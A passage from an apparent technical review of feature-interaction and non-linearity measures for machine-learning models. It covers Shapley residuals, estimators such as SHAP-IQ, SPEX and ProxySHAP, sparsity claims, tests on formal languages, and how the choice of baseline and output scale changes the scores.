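|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ to ½ | −1 to 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.9375 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 11 | 20 to 22 | 0.9998 | 0.9991 | 0.25 |

The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the function bends equally in every row. The linearity score and the forward-difference measure divide the deviation from a line by the total variation in the output, so a strong overall trend brings both measures closer to 1. The superposition test does not divide by anything, so its score stays constant.

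### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures how much information a Shapley value leaves out. If a feature contributes the same amount to every set of other features, its Shapley value describes that contribution completely. In the made-up review "not good", the Shapley value of "good" leaves information out, because the word contributes 0.6 on its own and −0.4 after "not".

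To calculate the residual for "good", they look for a new value function that changes by these amounts when "good" is added and does not change when "not" is added. No function can do both, so they take the closest one by least squares. Here it gives 0.35 to "good", 0.25 to "not", and 0.1, which is the Shapley value of "good", to both words together.

The residual is the list of mismatches that remain:

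| Step | Target change | Closest possible change | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" arrives first | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| "good" arrives after "not" | −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| "not" arrives first | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| "not" arrives after "good" | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Each mismatch has a magnitude of 0.25, a quarter of the magnitude of the interaction (−1.0), and the length of the list of mismatches (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.5. Dividing by the length of the target list, 0.72, gives a scaled residual of 0.69, close to the two-feature maximum of 0.71. The scaled residual for "not" is only 0.45, because the same interaction is smaller relative to that word's contributions.

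Kumar and colleagues found a similar case in a decision tree that uses the hour and the light level to predict whether an office is occupied. At hour 10 with a light reading of 320, the light raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value averages these to −0.04, which makes the light look unimportant. The scaled residual is again 0.69, which indicates that the small Shapley value should not be taken to mean the light is unimportant.

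A residual of zero means the feature has no interactions at that input and with that value function. A large residual does not identify which features it interacts with, but residuals for groups of features can. In x₁ + 2 · x₂ · x₃, for example, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, but the pair's residual is zero, so they interact only with each other.

As with interaction scores, correlation between features can produce residuals on its own if the value function is conditional. For example, for the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), if the features are standard normal and positively correlated, both residuals have a length of twice the correlation. Calculating the residuals exactly also requires the model's output for every set of features, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features.

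### Curvature or interaction?

Shapley residuals detect only interactions. They are zero for x² and for any other sum of single-feature curves, as long as the value function adds no effects from correlation between features. The other three measures respond to both curves and interactions but cannot separate them. The next table uses two independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The last three columns compare the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The residual is given as an unscaled length, which is the same for both features.

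| Function | Linearity score | Forward-difference measure | Superposition | Shapley residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁² + x₂² | 0.94 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 0.86 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Along the diagonal, the sum of squares is 2t² and the product is t², so the forward-difference measure is the same for both. Only the residual shows which of the two contains an interaction.

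If the features are independent, another way to separate curvature in single features from interactions is to fit the best additive model as well as the best linear one. The increase in R² from the linear to the additive model is due to curvature, and the share of variance the additive model leaves unexplained is due to interactions. For the sum of squares, the additive model explains all of the 0.06 of the variance that the linear model misses, while for the product it explains none of the missing 0.14.

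### Activation functions

Researchers have also scored the parts of a network separately. Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, measure how non-linear each activation function is on the values that actually reach it. Let X be those values and σ(X) the outputs. They first stretch and shift X to match the mean and covariance of the outputs, which gives T(X). The affinity score is then

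ρ = 1 − W(T(X), σ(X)) / √(2 · total variance of σ(X)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become the other. If the inputs to a ReLU are uniform between −1 and 1, the score is 0.68. If they are all positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the score is 1. For x² on inputs between 0 and 1, it is 0.82.

The score compares the distributions of inputs and outputs without accounting for which input produced which output. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, so is |2x − 1|, so this V-shaped function gets a perfect score of 1 even though the best linear fit to it has an R² of zero. The problem hardly affects functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, but it would matter for scoring whole layers this way.

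A list of such scores also does not measure the non-linearity of the network as a whole. As in the earlier two-ReLU example, ReLUs can combine into a linear function even when each scores 0.68. And the scores leave out the multiplications inside attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions.

Bouniot and colleagues ran image networks on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. In GoogLeNet (2014), scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. In the later ResNets, activations just after a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, scored close to 1. Leading networks tended to become more linear until vision transformers reversed the trend in 2020.

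But the choice of measure matters here too, because the affinity scores of activation functions and the R² of a linear fit may rank layers differently. When the researchers correlated the two measures within each network, the average correlation was 0.14, ranging from −0.48 for ResNets to 0.85 for DenseNets.

### Transformer layers

In a transformer, each layer adds an update to a running vector for every token. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) fitted a linear map from the vectors at one layer to those at the next and reported a score of 0.99, calculated much like R². *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) extended the score to models that handle images, treating text and image tokens separately.

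Most of that 0.99 comes from each layer copying the running vector forward before adding its update. If the update has 1% of the vector's variance and is uncorrelated with it, the score is 1/1.01 = 0.99 even if a linear map cannot predict the update at all. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the score fell considerably when they measured it on the updates alone.

An earlier measure, in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), scores a component by the cosine similarity between its output and a linear approximation. This measure has a different weakness in that it ignores length, so an operation that rescales every vector to length 1 would count as perfectly linear.

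Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoids both problems by fitting only the output of the feed-forward block and measuring the fit with R². This block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 across the twelve blocks of GPT-2, an early language model. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function but a very different pattern of R² values, so training must determine much of the result.

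The method used to fit a linear approximation can distort the measured non-linearity. For one GPT-2 block, a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps reached an R² of only 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. The first score was low mainly because training was slow, but it could have been mistaken for a sign of non-linearity.

Even an exact R² close to 1 can be misleading. In the GPT-2 block that scored 0.996, the median R² across individual output coordinates was only 0.16, because one coordinate varied so much more than the rest that it dominated the overall score. In llama-160m, the first block scored 0.96, yet replacing it with its linear fit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 76 points from about 41.

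Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measures non-linearity by how much perplexity rises when a linear map replaces a feed-forward block. Replacing one block at a time in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by between 0.4% and 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, while replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. The increase also depended on context. Balogh listed the tokens that most needed the non-linear computation in one layer of GPT-2 Medium. Of those that appeared again in other Wikipedia articles, fewer than a third still needed it.

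Linear replacements for parts of a network may work individually but fail when combined. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fits linear maps to whole transformer blocks, including attention, in Mistral 7B, and reports an R² that rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing the last block raised perplexity by 1.7 points, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changed the inputs to the next block, so the later linear maps received data unlike the data they were fitted to.

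Whipp also tested whether simple pairwise interactions could explain what the linear fits miss. Adding 16 learned products, each of two weighted sums of the block's inputs, raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most. The gain was no larger in the more non-linear blocks. More products or higher-order terms might do better, but a short list of pairwise interactions would leave out most of these blocks' non-linear behaviour.

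## How are interactions computed when a model has hundreds or thousands of inputs?

The exact formulas for most interaction indices need the model's output for every subset of the features. With 20 features, that means 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs of the model, and each further feature doubles the number. There are also too many scores to compute, since a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Practical methods therefore either estimate the scores from a sample of subsets or assume that most interactions are negligible and search for the rest.

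### Sampling orders and sets

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley-Taylor index but samples only some of the possible feature orders, as Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true score. Its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. But scoring every pair in a single order of 1,000 features requires 500,501 runs of the model.

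For the Shapley interaction index, each ordering of the features gives information only about pairs of adjacent features. An ordering of 1,000 features takes 2,000 model runs but updates the estimates for only 999 pairs, or 0.2% of all pairs.

Preselecting influential features, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for their text models, takes much less computation. Twelve selected words require only 4,096 model runs, one for each subset. But the selection may include the wrong words, and the scores cover only contexts in which the other words stay fixed.

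Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to use every run for every score. They rewrite an interaction index as a weighted sum over all sets T,

I(S) = sum over all T of w(T, S) · [v(T) − v(∅)],

where the weight depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S it contains. The weight is positive if T lacks an even number of those members and negative if it lacks an odd number. The method then samples sets T and averages the weighted outputs.

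For example, sampling can estimate the Banzhaf score of "not" and "good" in the imaginary review "not very good". Each sample is the model's output for one of the eight sets of words, chosen at random, multiplied by 4 if the set contains both "not" and "good" or neither, and by −4 if it contains exactly one. The eight possible results are −2, −2, 0, 0, −2.4, 0.4, −3.6 and 0.4. Their average is −1.15, the correct score, but their standard deviation is about 1.4, so the typical error is 0.14 when averaging 100 samples and 0.014 when averaging 10,000.

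This noise depends on the size of the outputs as well as on the interaction. If the review had another word that always lowered the output by 5, the interaction would be the same, but the result would shift up or down by 20 whenever the sampled set contained that word.

To limit the noise, SHAP-IQ runs the model on all the smallest and largest sets, as far as the budget allows, and samples the rest. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased and that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled sets and σ² is the variance of a single result. On reviews of 14 words and images divided into 14 regions, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling orders of the inputs. However, when they combined the scores into n-Shapley values, the results were better without the sampled part, so the noise from sampling did more harm than the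 bias from leaving it out.

The noise grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. For the Shapley interaction index and a group of s ≥ 2 features, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves that the variance of this kind of estimate is at most proportional to

(largest output)² · d^(s−1) / K,

if every set size is equally likely. It also gives matching lower bounds. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the typical error to 1% of the largest output with 1,000 features would take about 10 million runs for pairs and 10 billion for triples.

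To reduce the noise, *SVARM-IQ* (2024) sorts the sampled sets separately for each group of inputs, by size and by which of the group's members they contain. It then averages the model's outputs within each category and combines the averages.

### Fitting the scores by regression

Regression methods find the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs, instead of averaging those outputs. KernelSHAP, a common estimator of Shapley values, fits an additive formula to the outputs for a sample of sets of inputs. It extends easily to Faith-Shap, because Faith-Shap is defined as a least-squares fit.

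Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the Shapley interaction index has a similar definition for pairs, which had been an open question. For larger groups, they conjecture one and checked it numerically. The formula for pairs predicts a set's output by adding the Shapley values of its features and subtracting half the score of every pair with exactly one member in the set. In "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.1 and the pair's score is −1.0, so the prediction for "good" alone is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is the correct output.

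If a model has no interactions among three or more features, regression recovers the exact pair scores once it has enough suitable sets of features, while SHAP-IQ's estimates remain noisy. But 1,000 features and their pairs have 500,500 unknown scores, and without further assumptions the fit needs at least that many model runs. Regression estimates also aren't guaranteed to be unbiased, as SHAP-IQ's are, and interactions among three or more features can distort a fit that includes only pairs.

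In the SHAP-IQ experiments, regression estimated Faith-Shap more accurately than SHAP-IQ did for the text model, but less accurately for a synthetic function of 30 features. That function contained interactions of all sizes, which probably explains the difference.

These estimators are available in *shapiq* (2024), a software library with benchmark tasks. For tasks with up to 16 features, the benchmark stores the output for every set of features (at most 65,536), so users can compare an estimate with the exact score.

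### SPEX and error-correcting codes

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) assumes that the value function is sparse, meaning that a few large interactions account for most of its behaviour. It searches for these interactions without checking every group of inputs or trying to estimate every score.

They describe the value function by its Fourier coefficients instead of its Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a group S is

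F(S) = (1/2^d) · sum over all sets T of (−1)^(number of features that T and S share) · v(T).

F is large if the output tends to differ between sets with an odd number of the group's features and sets with an even number. Multiplying F by (−2)^|S| gives the Banzhaf interaction score. For "not good", F is (0 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5)/4 = −0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives −1.0, as before.

This choice reduces the effect of noise. The Möbius coefficient of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, the coefficient's typical error is 32 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages the errors instead. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise.

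With its usual settings, SPEX works as follows:

1. Connect each feature to a random selection of eight switches. A feature is present if an odd number of its switches are on. Run the model for all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the switches.
2. Calculate the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of the Fourier coefficients of many groups. If the value function is sparse, many of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.
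3. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, repeat the runs with some features flipped, so that they are present where they were absent and the other way round. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped features. The pattern of sign changes over many repeats identifies the group.
4. Do all this for three different random connections. Subtract each identified coefficient from the sums that contain it, which can leave a single large coefficient in a sum that had two. Continue until no new groups appear.

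Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 features. SPEX needs only 55, because it chooses which features to flip with a BCH code, a code that corrects errors in digital transmissions. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, but it works reliably only for groups of up to about five features. In total, SPEX uses 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 runs, including those without flips. For inputs of 14 features or fewer, the same settings require more runs than there are sets of features.

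Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the R² of an explanation's predictions for 10,000 random masks. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, and a random one removes about half. The first four rows of the table are for a small sentiment model, and the last two are for Llama 3.2 3B, a language model. The additive fit has no interactions.

| Input | Runs per input | SPEX | Additive fit | Fit with all pairs |
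|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Film review, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film review, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Film review, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| Question about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| Question about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

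SPEX always beats the additive fit, but its advantage shrinks for long inputs. In the longest reviews it found 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words, and left 29% of the variance unexplained. That variance could come from many small effects or from large ones that SPEX missed. Where checking every group is feasible, it can work better than SPEX. For questions about 16 to 31 sentences, a fit with all groups of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

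### Decision trees as stand-ins

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report explanations as faithful as those from SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. They add the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, so that if three features have a large joint coefficient, their pairs usually do too. To test this, they applied SPEX to 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time on average. However, the test can only include interactions that SPEX found.

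ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Each tree repeatedly splits the masks by whether a particular feature is present, so it builds larger interactions out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, starting from the leaves. At each split, the average of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients for groups of features without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the coefficients for groups with it. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions almost as well as the full set.

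Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d · log₂ d masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. The explanations were about 15–25% more faithful than an additive fit, averaged over four datasets. Because training the trees takes time, ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast as SPEX for the sentiment model and five times as fast for the captioning model.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX, in May 2026. ProxySHAP calculates interaction scores directly from the leaves of the trees. A set of features reaches a given leaf only if it contains certain features and lacks certain others, so a leaf contributes to a group's score only if all the group's features occur on the path to it. This avoids ProxySPEX's Fourier step, in which the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees.

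ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' mistakes by applying SHAP-IQ's estimator to the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, then adding the result to the trees' scores. If the trees fit well, this difference is small and so is the noise. But the noise grows with the number of features and the size of the groups, so the paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than d^(k−1) for interactions of order k. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the explanations.

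Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 features. The evidence for its accuracy is weaker on large inputs, because measuring error requires exact scores, which were available above 25 features only in special cases. In one such case, the explained model was made of decision trees, which favours ProxySHAP because it is also based on trees. ProxySHAP also did well on smaller inputs to vision and language networks, so this advantage cannot explain all of its success.

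*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) also uses ProxySPEX to select important interactions, but estimates only Shapley values. A Shapley value depends only on the Fourier coefficients of groups with an odd number of features, so the method can ignore pairs.

### Do trained networks have few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that trained networks usually encode only a few salient Möbius interactions per input. In support, *HarsanyiNet* (2023) calculated the coefficients of all 2^d groups for trained networks and found that most were close to zero.

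Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out conditions under which this should happen:

- Groups of more than M features have Möbius coefficients of zero.
- The average output for the correct answer rises as more features are present.
- The average output does not fall too fast as features disappear. With m′ of m features left, it is at least (m′/m)^p times as large, for some constant p.

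They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as features. Of the 1,024 possible groups of these words, an average of 29 to 51 had coefficients of at least 5% of the largest one, depending on the model. The second condition held for 85–90% of the sentences. The other sentences had roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many salient interactions, still a small share of the total.

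Ren and colleagues say some sentences break the second condition because the model was not fully trained, but negation can have the same effect. Suppose the correct answer for "not good" is "negative", and the model's support for that answer is 0 with no words, −0.6 with only "good", 0.1 with only "not" and 0.5 with both. The average support falls from 0 with no words to −0.25 with one word, then rises to 0.5 with two.

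The proof also does not establish that the interactions are sparse. Its conditions limit the sum of all coefficients of a given group size, in which positive and negative coefficients can cancel. To turn this into a limit on the number of salient interactions, Ren and colleagues divide by the share of the total strength that survives the cancellation, which gives back the sum of the absolute coefficients. The bound therefore means only that, for example, a total strength of 10 can contain at most 100 interactions of strength 0.1. Sparsity depends on how much cancels out, which the conditions do not determine.

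An OR relationship shows why the first condition is needed. Suppose a network recognises the sky if at least one of ten image patches is blue, and all ten are. The output is 1 when any patches are present and 0 when none are, which meets the second and third conditions. Yet all 1,023 non-empty groups of patches have Möbius coefficients of 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues list this as an exception and suggest treating an OR relationship as a single concept. Their other exceptions are random noise in the output, outputs that depend only on how many features are present, periodic functions, and tasks that require every input, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones.

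Bordt and von Luxburg measured high average interaction sizes in some tabular classifiers, which conflicts with the claim's first condition, although none of those models was a deep network. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from Zhang's group, reports that an optimised extraction method gives sparser interactions than the original Möbius coefficients. The number of salient interactions therefore depends partly on the method, not only on the network. Tests on ten words per sentence also provide little evidence of how that number grows in a text of 1,000 words.

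Sparsity in Möbius coefficients also differs from the Fourier sparsity that SPEX requires. An output that is 1 only when ten particular features are all present has one non-zero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 equally small Fourier coefficients. An output that depends only on whether an odd or even number of these features is present has one non-zero Fourier coefficient, apart from a constant, but a non-zero Möbius coefficient for every group of them. The difference is small for groups of two or three features, since an output that is 1 only when three features are all present has just eight Fourier coefficients.

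### When the assumptions fail

If a value function has too many large coefficients, SPEX's sums contain several at once and it may fail to identify the groups, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. ProxySPEX's trees have a different weakness. They poorly fitted a function that Butler and colleagues built from ten random groups of five features, without any effects from smaller groups. Each group's effect depends on whether an odd or even number of its five features are present. This can't be predicted from only four of the features, so no early split improves the trees' predictions of that effect.

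Both of these failures would show up as low faithfulness, but others may not. For example, a model might approve a contract only if twenty particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all twenty about once in a million, so 43,008 random masks would have only a 4% chance of including one that does. An explanation could therefore predict the outputs for random masks almost perfectly and still be wrong about the complete contract, which contains all twenty words. A simple safeguard is to compare the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs for the complete input and for versions with only one or two words removed.

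## Do the scores recover rules a model is known to follow, and which choices change them?

Scores can predict a model's outputs well without identifying the rule that produces them. Testing whether they identify the rule requires a model whose rule is already known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) produced such models by training small networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

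### Three formal languages

Each network learned to tell well-formed strings from copies with a small error.

| Language | Rule | Example | Pairs that should interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random | aabcb | the first two symbols |
| Dyck-2 | round and square brackets nest correctly | ([])() | each opening bracket and its closing bracket |
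| Palindromes | the second half mirrors the first in capitals | abBA | each symbol and its mirror image |

The networks had one layer with 20 hidden units. Jumelet and Zuidema trained them until they classified every string correctly, including strings not used in training. The published scores are for LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

For each symbol in a string, the researchers ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and noted where its expected partner ranked. An average rank of 1 means the partner always came first. Random scores give about 0.5.

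They compared the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, Archipelago, Integrated Hessians, two versions of the Hessian at the input, and group ablation, which removes two symbols at once and records the change in output. They also varied the baseline. The simplest was a vector of zeros. For brackets, they tried a swap that turns each absent round bracket into a square one and the other way round. Other baselines came from the data, such as complete well-formed strings, single symbols drawn by frequency, or symbols drawn to fit those still present. These are the average ranks for Dyck-2:

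| Method | Zero vector | Swapped brackets | Well-formed strings | Single symbols by frequency | Symbols that fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | | |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | | |

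The Hessian at the input needs no baseline and scored 0.41, worse than chance.

The zero-vector baseline also did badly in the other two languages. For palindromes, no method scored above 0.51 with it. Group ablation and both Shapley-based indices reached 1.00 when the baselines were well-formed strings. In the identity language, the same three methods and Integrated Hessians reached 1.00 with well-formed strings. Archipelago scored 0.24 with well-formed strings and 1.00 with corrupted ones.

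### Why only some combinations worked

The swap works because it keeps every input inside the language's alphabet and breaks the rule in a way that shows which brackets belong together. Take the string "()[]" and an ideal network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 otherwise. Swapping both round brackets leaves the string well-formed, but swapping only one does not. With the square brackets unchanged, the discrete derivative of the round pair is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, the derivative is 1 in some contexts and −1 in others. The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor average these derivatives over contexts, and both give each matched pair 4/3 and every other pair 1/3.

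Replacing brackets with the zero vector leaves holes in the string, and the grammar does not define the correct output for a string with holes. If the network rejects all such strings, its output is 1 only when all four brackets are present, as in the earlier product of four features. Every pair then gets the same score, so the scores cannot be used to identify the partners, even though the index is working correctly. If the network responds to holes in some other way, the scores reflect that response instead of the grammar.

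Archipelago gives odd results because it inserts each group alone into the baseline. In a well-formed baseline string of the identity language, the first two symbols already match, so inserting another matching pair changes nothing, but in a corrupted string the same insertion repairs the error.

Group ablation removes a pair of brackets by swapping both, which doesn't change the output if the brackets match. The published formula subtracts the output after removal from the original output, so matched pairs score 0 and other pairs score about 1. The perfect rank therefore requires reversing the scale, so that the smallest drop counts as the strongest interaction.

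Among the gradient methods, the Hessian at the input can miss interactions where the output is flat, as in the exclusive-or example. Integrated Hessians avoid this, but their path from one bracket to another passes through vectors that don't represent any bracket.

Perfect accuracy on Dyck-2 does not strictly require a network to learn the grammar, although Jumelet and Zuidema reason that it does. A network that only counted brackets would also reach perfect accuracy, because changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one kind. But such a network would treat every round closing bracket as an equally good partner for a round opening one, so the average rank of 1.00 is evidence that the network had learned nesting. This argument relies on the scores being tested, although a wrong method would be unlikely to produce perfect ranks by accident.

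### Newer tests with known interactions

Correct scores derived from synthetic data may be wrong for an imperfect model trained on that data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for feature attribution, describes this problem and addresses it by using handcrafted models.

Oh measured this difference by explaining both the true function and models fitted to noisy samples from it. With the true function, n-Shapley values ranked the truly interacting pairs first for every input. With fitted models, 94–95% of the top-ranked pairs were correct. The H-statistic's percentage of correct pairs dropped much further, from 100% with the true function to 15% with a neural network.

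*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compares more methods on twelve functions with known interactions, including the ten used to test Neural Interaction Detection.

| Method | Share of true pairs in the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.94 |
| TreeSHAP interaction values | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | 0.77 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.72 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.67 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.56 |
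| H-statistic | 0.48 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because TreeSHAP and the H-statistic were applied to boosted trees, while Integrated Hessians and Neural Interaction Detection were applied to a softplus network. Still, Integrated Hessians did far better here than on brackets, probably because these features are continuous, so the points along the path are ordinary inputs.

The answer key also has faults. It labels 104 pairs as interacting across the ten older functions. Gao and Sun calculated that 40 of these interactions are weaker than 2% of the standard deviation of the function's output, mostly because the key splits larger interactions into pairs. Two of the 40 pairs do not interact at all over the range of the data.

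Fitted models add interactions that are not in the data. When Gao and Sun trained boosted trees on purely additive data with 50 features, about three pairs per model exceeded the same 2% threshold. They removed most of these by training a second model on separate data and keeping only the pairs whose pattern the second model reproduced strongly enough. Across 120 additive datasets, this procedure reported a false pair in only seven. The discarded pairs were real interactions in the first model, so a test of faithfulness to that model should count them as correct.

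### Baseline

Swapping brackets has no obvious equivalent for ordinary words, so when Jumelet and Zuidema tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, they looked for strong interactions between each word and the word it depends on grammatically. The zero vector, a poor baseline for the formal languages, gave the two Shapley-based indices their best results here. Replacing it with the padding token, which normally fills unused space after a text, lowered the Shapley interaction index's score from 0.75 to 0.67 but raised group ablation's from 0.70 to 0.76. Which of these two methods scored higher therefore depended on the baseline, although both baselines represent missing input. Nobody knows how far RoBERTa relies on grammatical dependencies, so we can't tell from these scores which baseline is better.

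Replacing input features with either zeros or averages can create unnatural inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example of black or grey dots in an image, which add information where there should be none. For text, it recommends a mask token and argues that this avoids the problem. That is plausible for a model trained to fill in masked words, but less so for one trained only to predict the next word.

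*TN-SHAP-G* compared three baselines for a network that classifies molecules. The network's outputs for different sets of atoms had a standard deviation of about 0.2 with a baseline of zeros or averages, and about 6.5 with a baseline of ones. Interaction scores are differences between such outputs, so a baseline of ones can greatly inflate them. It also made the method's estimates of pair scores less accurate, although the estimates of Shapley values were good with all three baselines.

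Replacements drawn from real data look more natural but have meanings of their own. If "awful" replaces "good" in "not good", the new word also interacts with "not". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) found that such interactions can push the output consistently in one direction and bias Shapley values in BERT and RoBERTa. Random draws also make the scores unstable. When Oh repeatedly drew a new set of 100 background rows for the same model and inputs, the n-Shapley scores of true pairs had a standard deviation of about 31% of their mean.

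### Output scale

In a two-class classifier, the raw score behind a probability p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model is additive in log-odds, starts from 0 and has two features worth 2 each. The log-odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the interaction is

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28.

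The second feature adds less probability than the first because the probability is already close to 1. The sign depends on the starting point:

| Log-odds at the baseline | Interaction in log-odds | In probability | In log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

The features could therefore seem redundant, independent or complementary in the same additive model. Conversely, if two features each add 0.2 to a probability of 0.5, they do not interact in probability, but their interaction in log-odds is +0.50.

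Single-feature scores also change between log-odds and probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a model whose most important features are ranked differently on the two scales. However, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that any cut-off in log-odds has an equivalent cut-off in probability, so the decisions are identical.

Converting probabilities to log-odds can show whether a levelled-off probability explains an interaction. In the earlier example of "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the three extra adjectives raised the log-odds of a negative review from 6.26 to 6.44. This is a small rise for three strongly negative words, so the probability scale alone does not explain their redundancy.

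### Removable interactions

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, such as memory. Many interactions are hard to interpret if we don't know how the probability relates to that quantity.

Changing the scale on which the same facts are expressed can make an interaction appear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although both are increases of 10 km/h.

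An interaction is removable if some change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs makes it disappear. Crossover interactions, in which a feature's effect changes direction, are not removable. The example "not good" has a crossover, because "good" raises the output on its own and lowers it after "not". For any increasing rescaling g, the interaction is

[g(−0.5) − g(−0.1)] + [g(0) − g(0.6)].

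Both brackets are negative whatever g is, so the interaction stays negative. By contrast, the earlier interaction of +0.7 between "bad" and "awful" can be removed. The outputs were 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.9, and stretching the bottom of the scale enough would make the words' effects additive. With more than two features, this check applies to one context at a time. An average over contexts can hide a crossover that occurs in only some of them.

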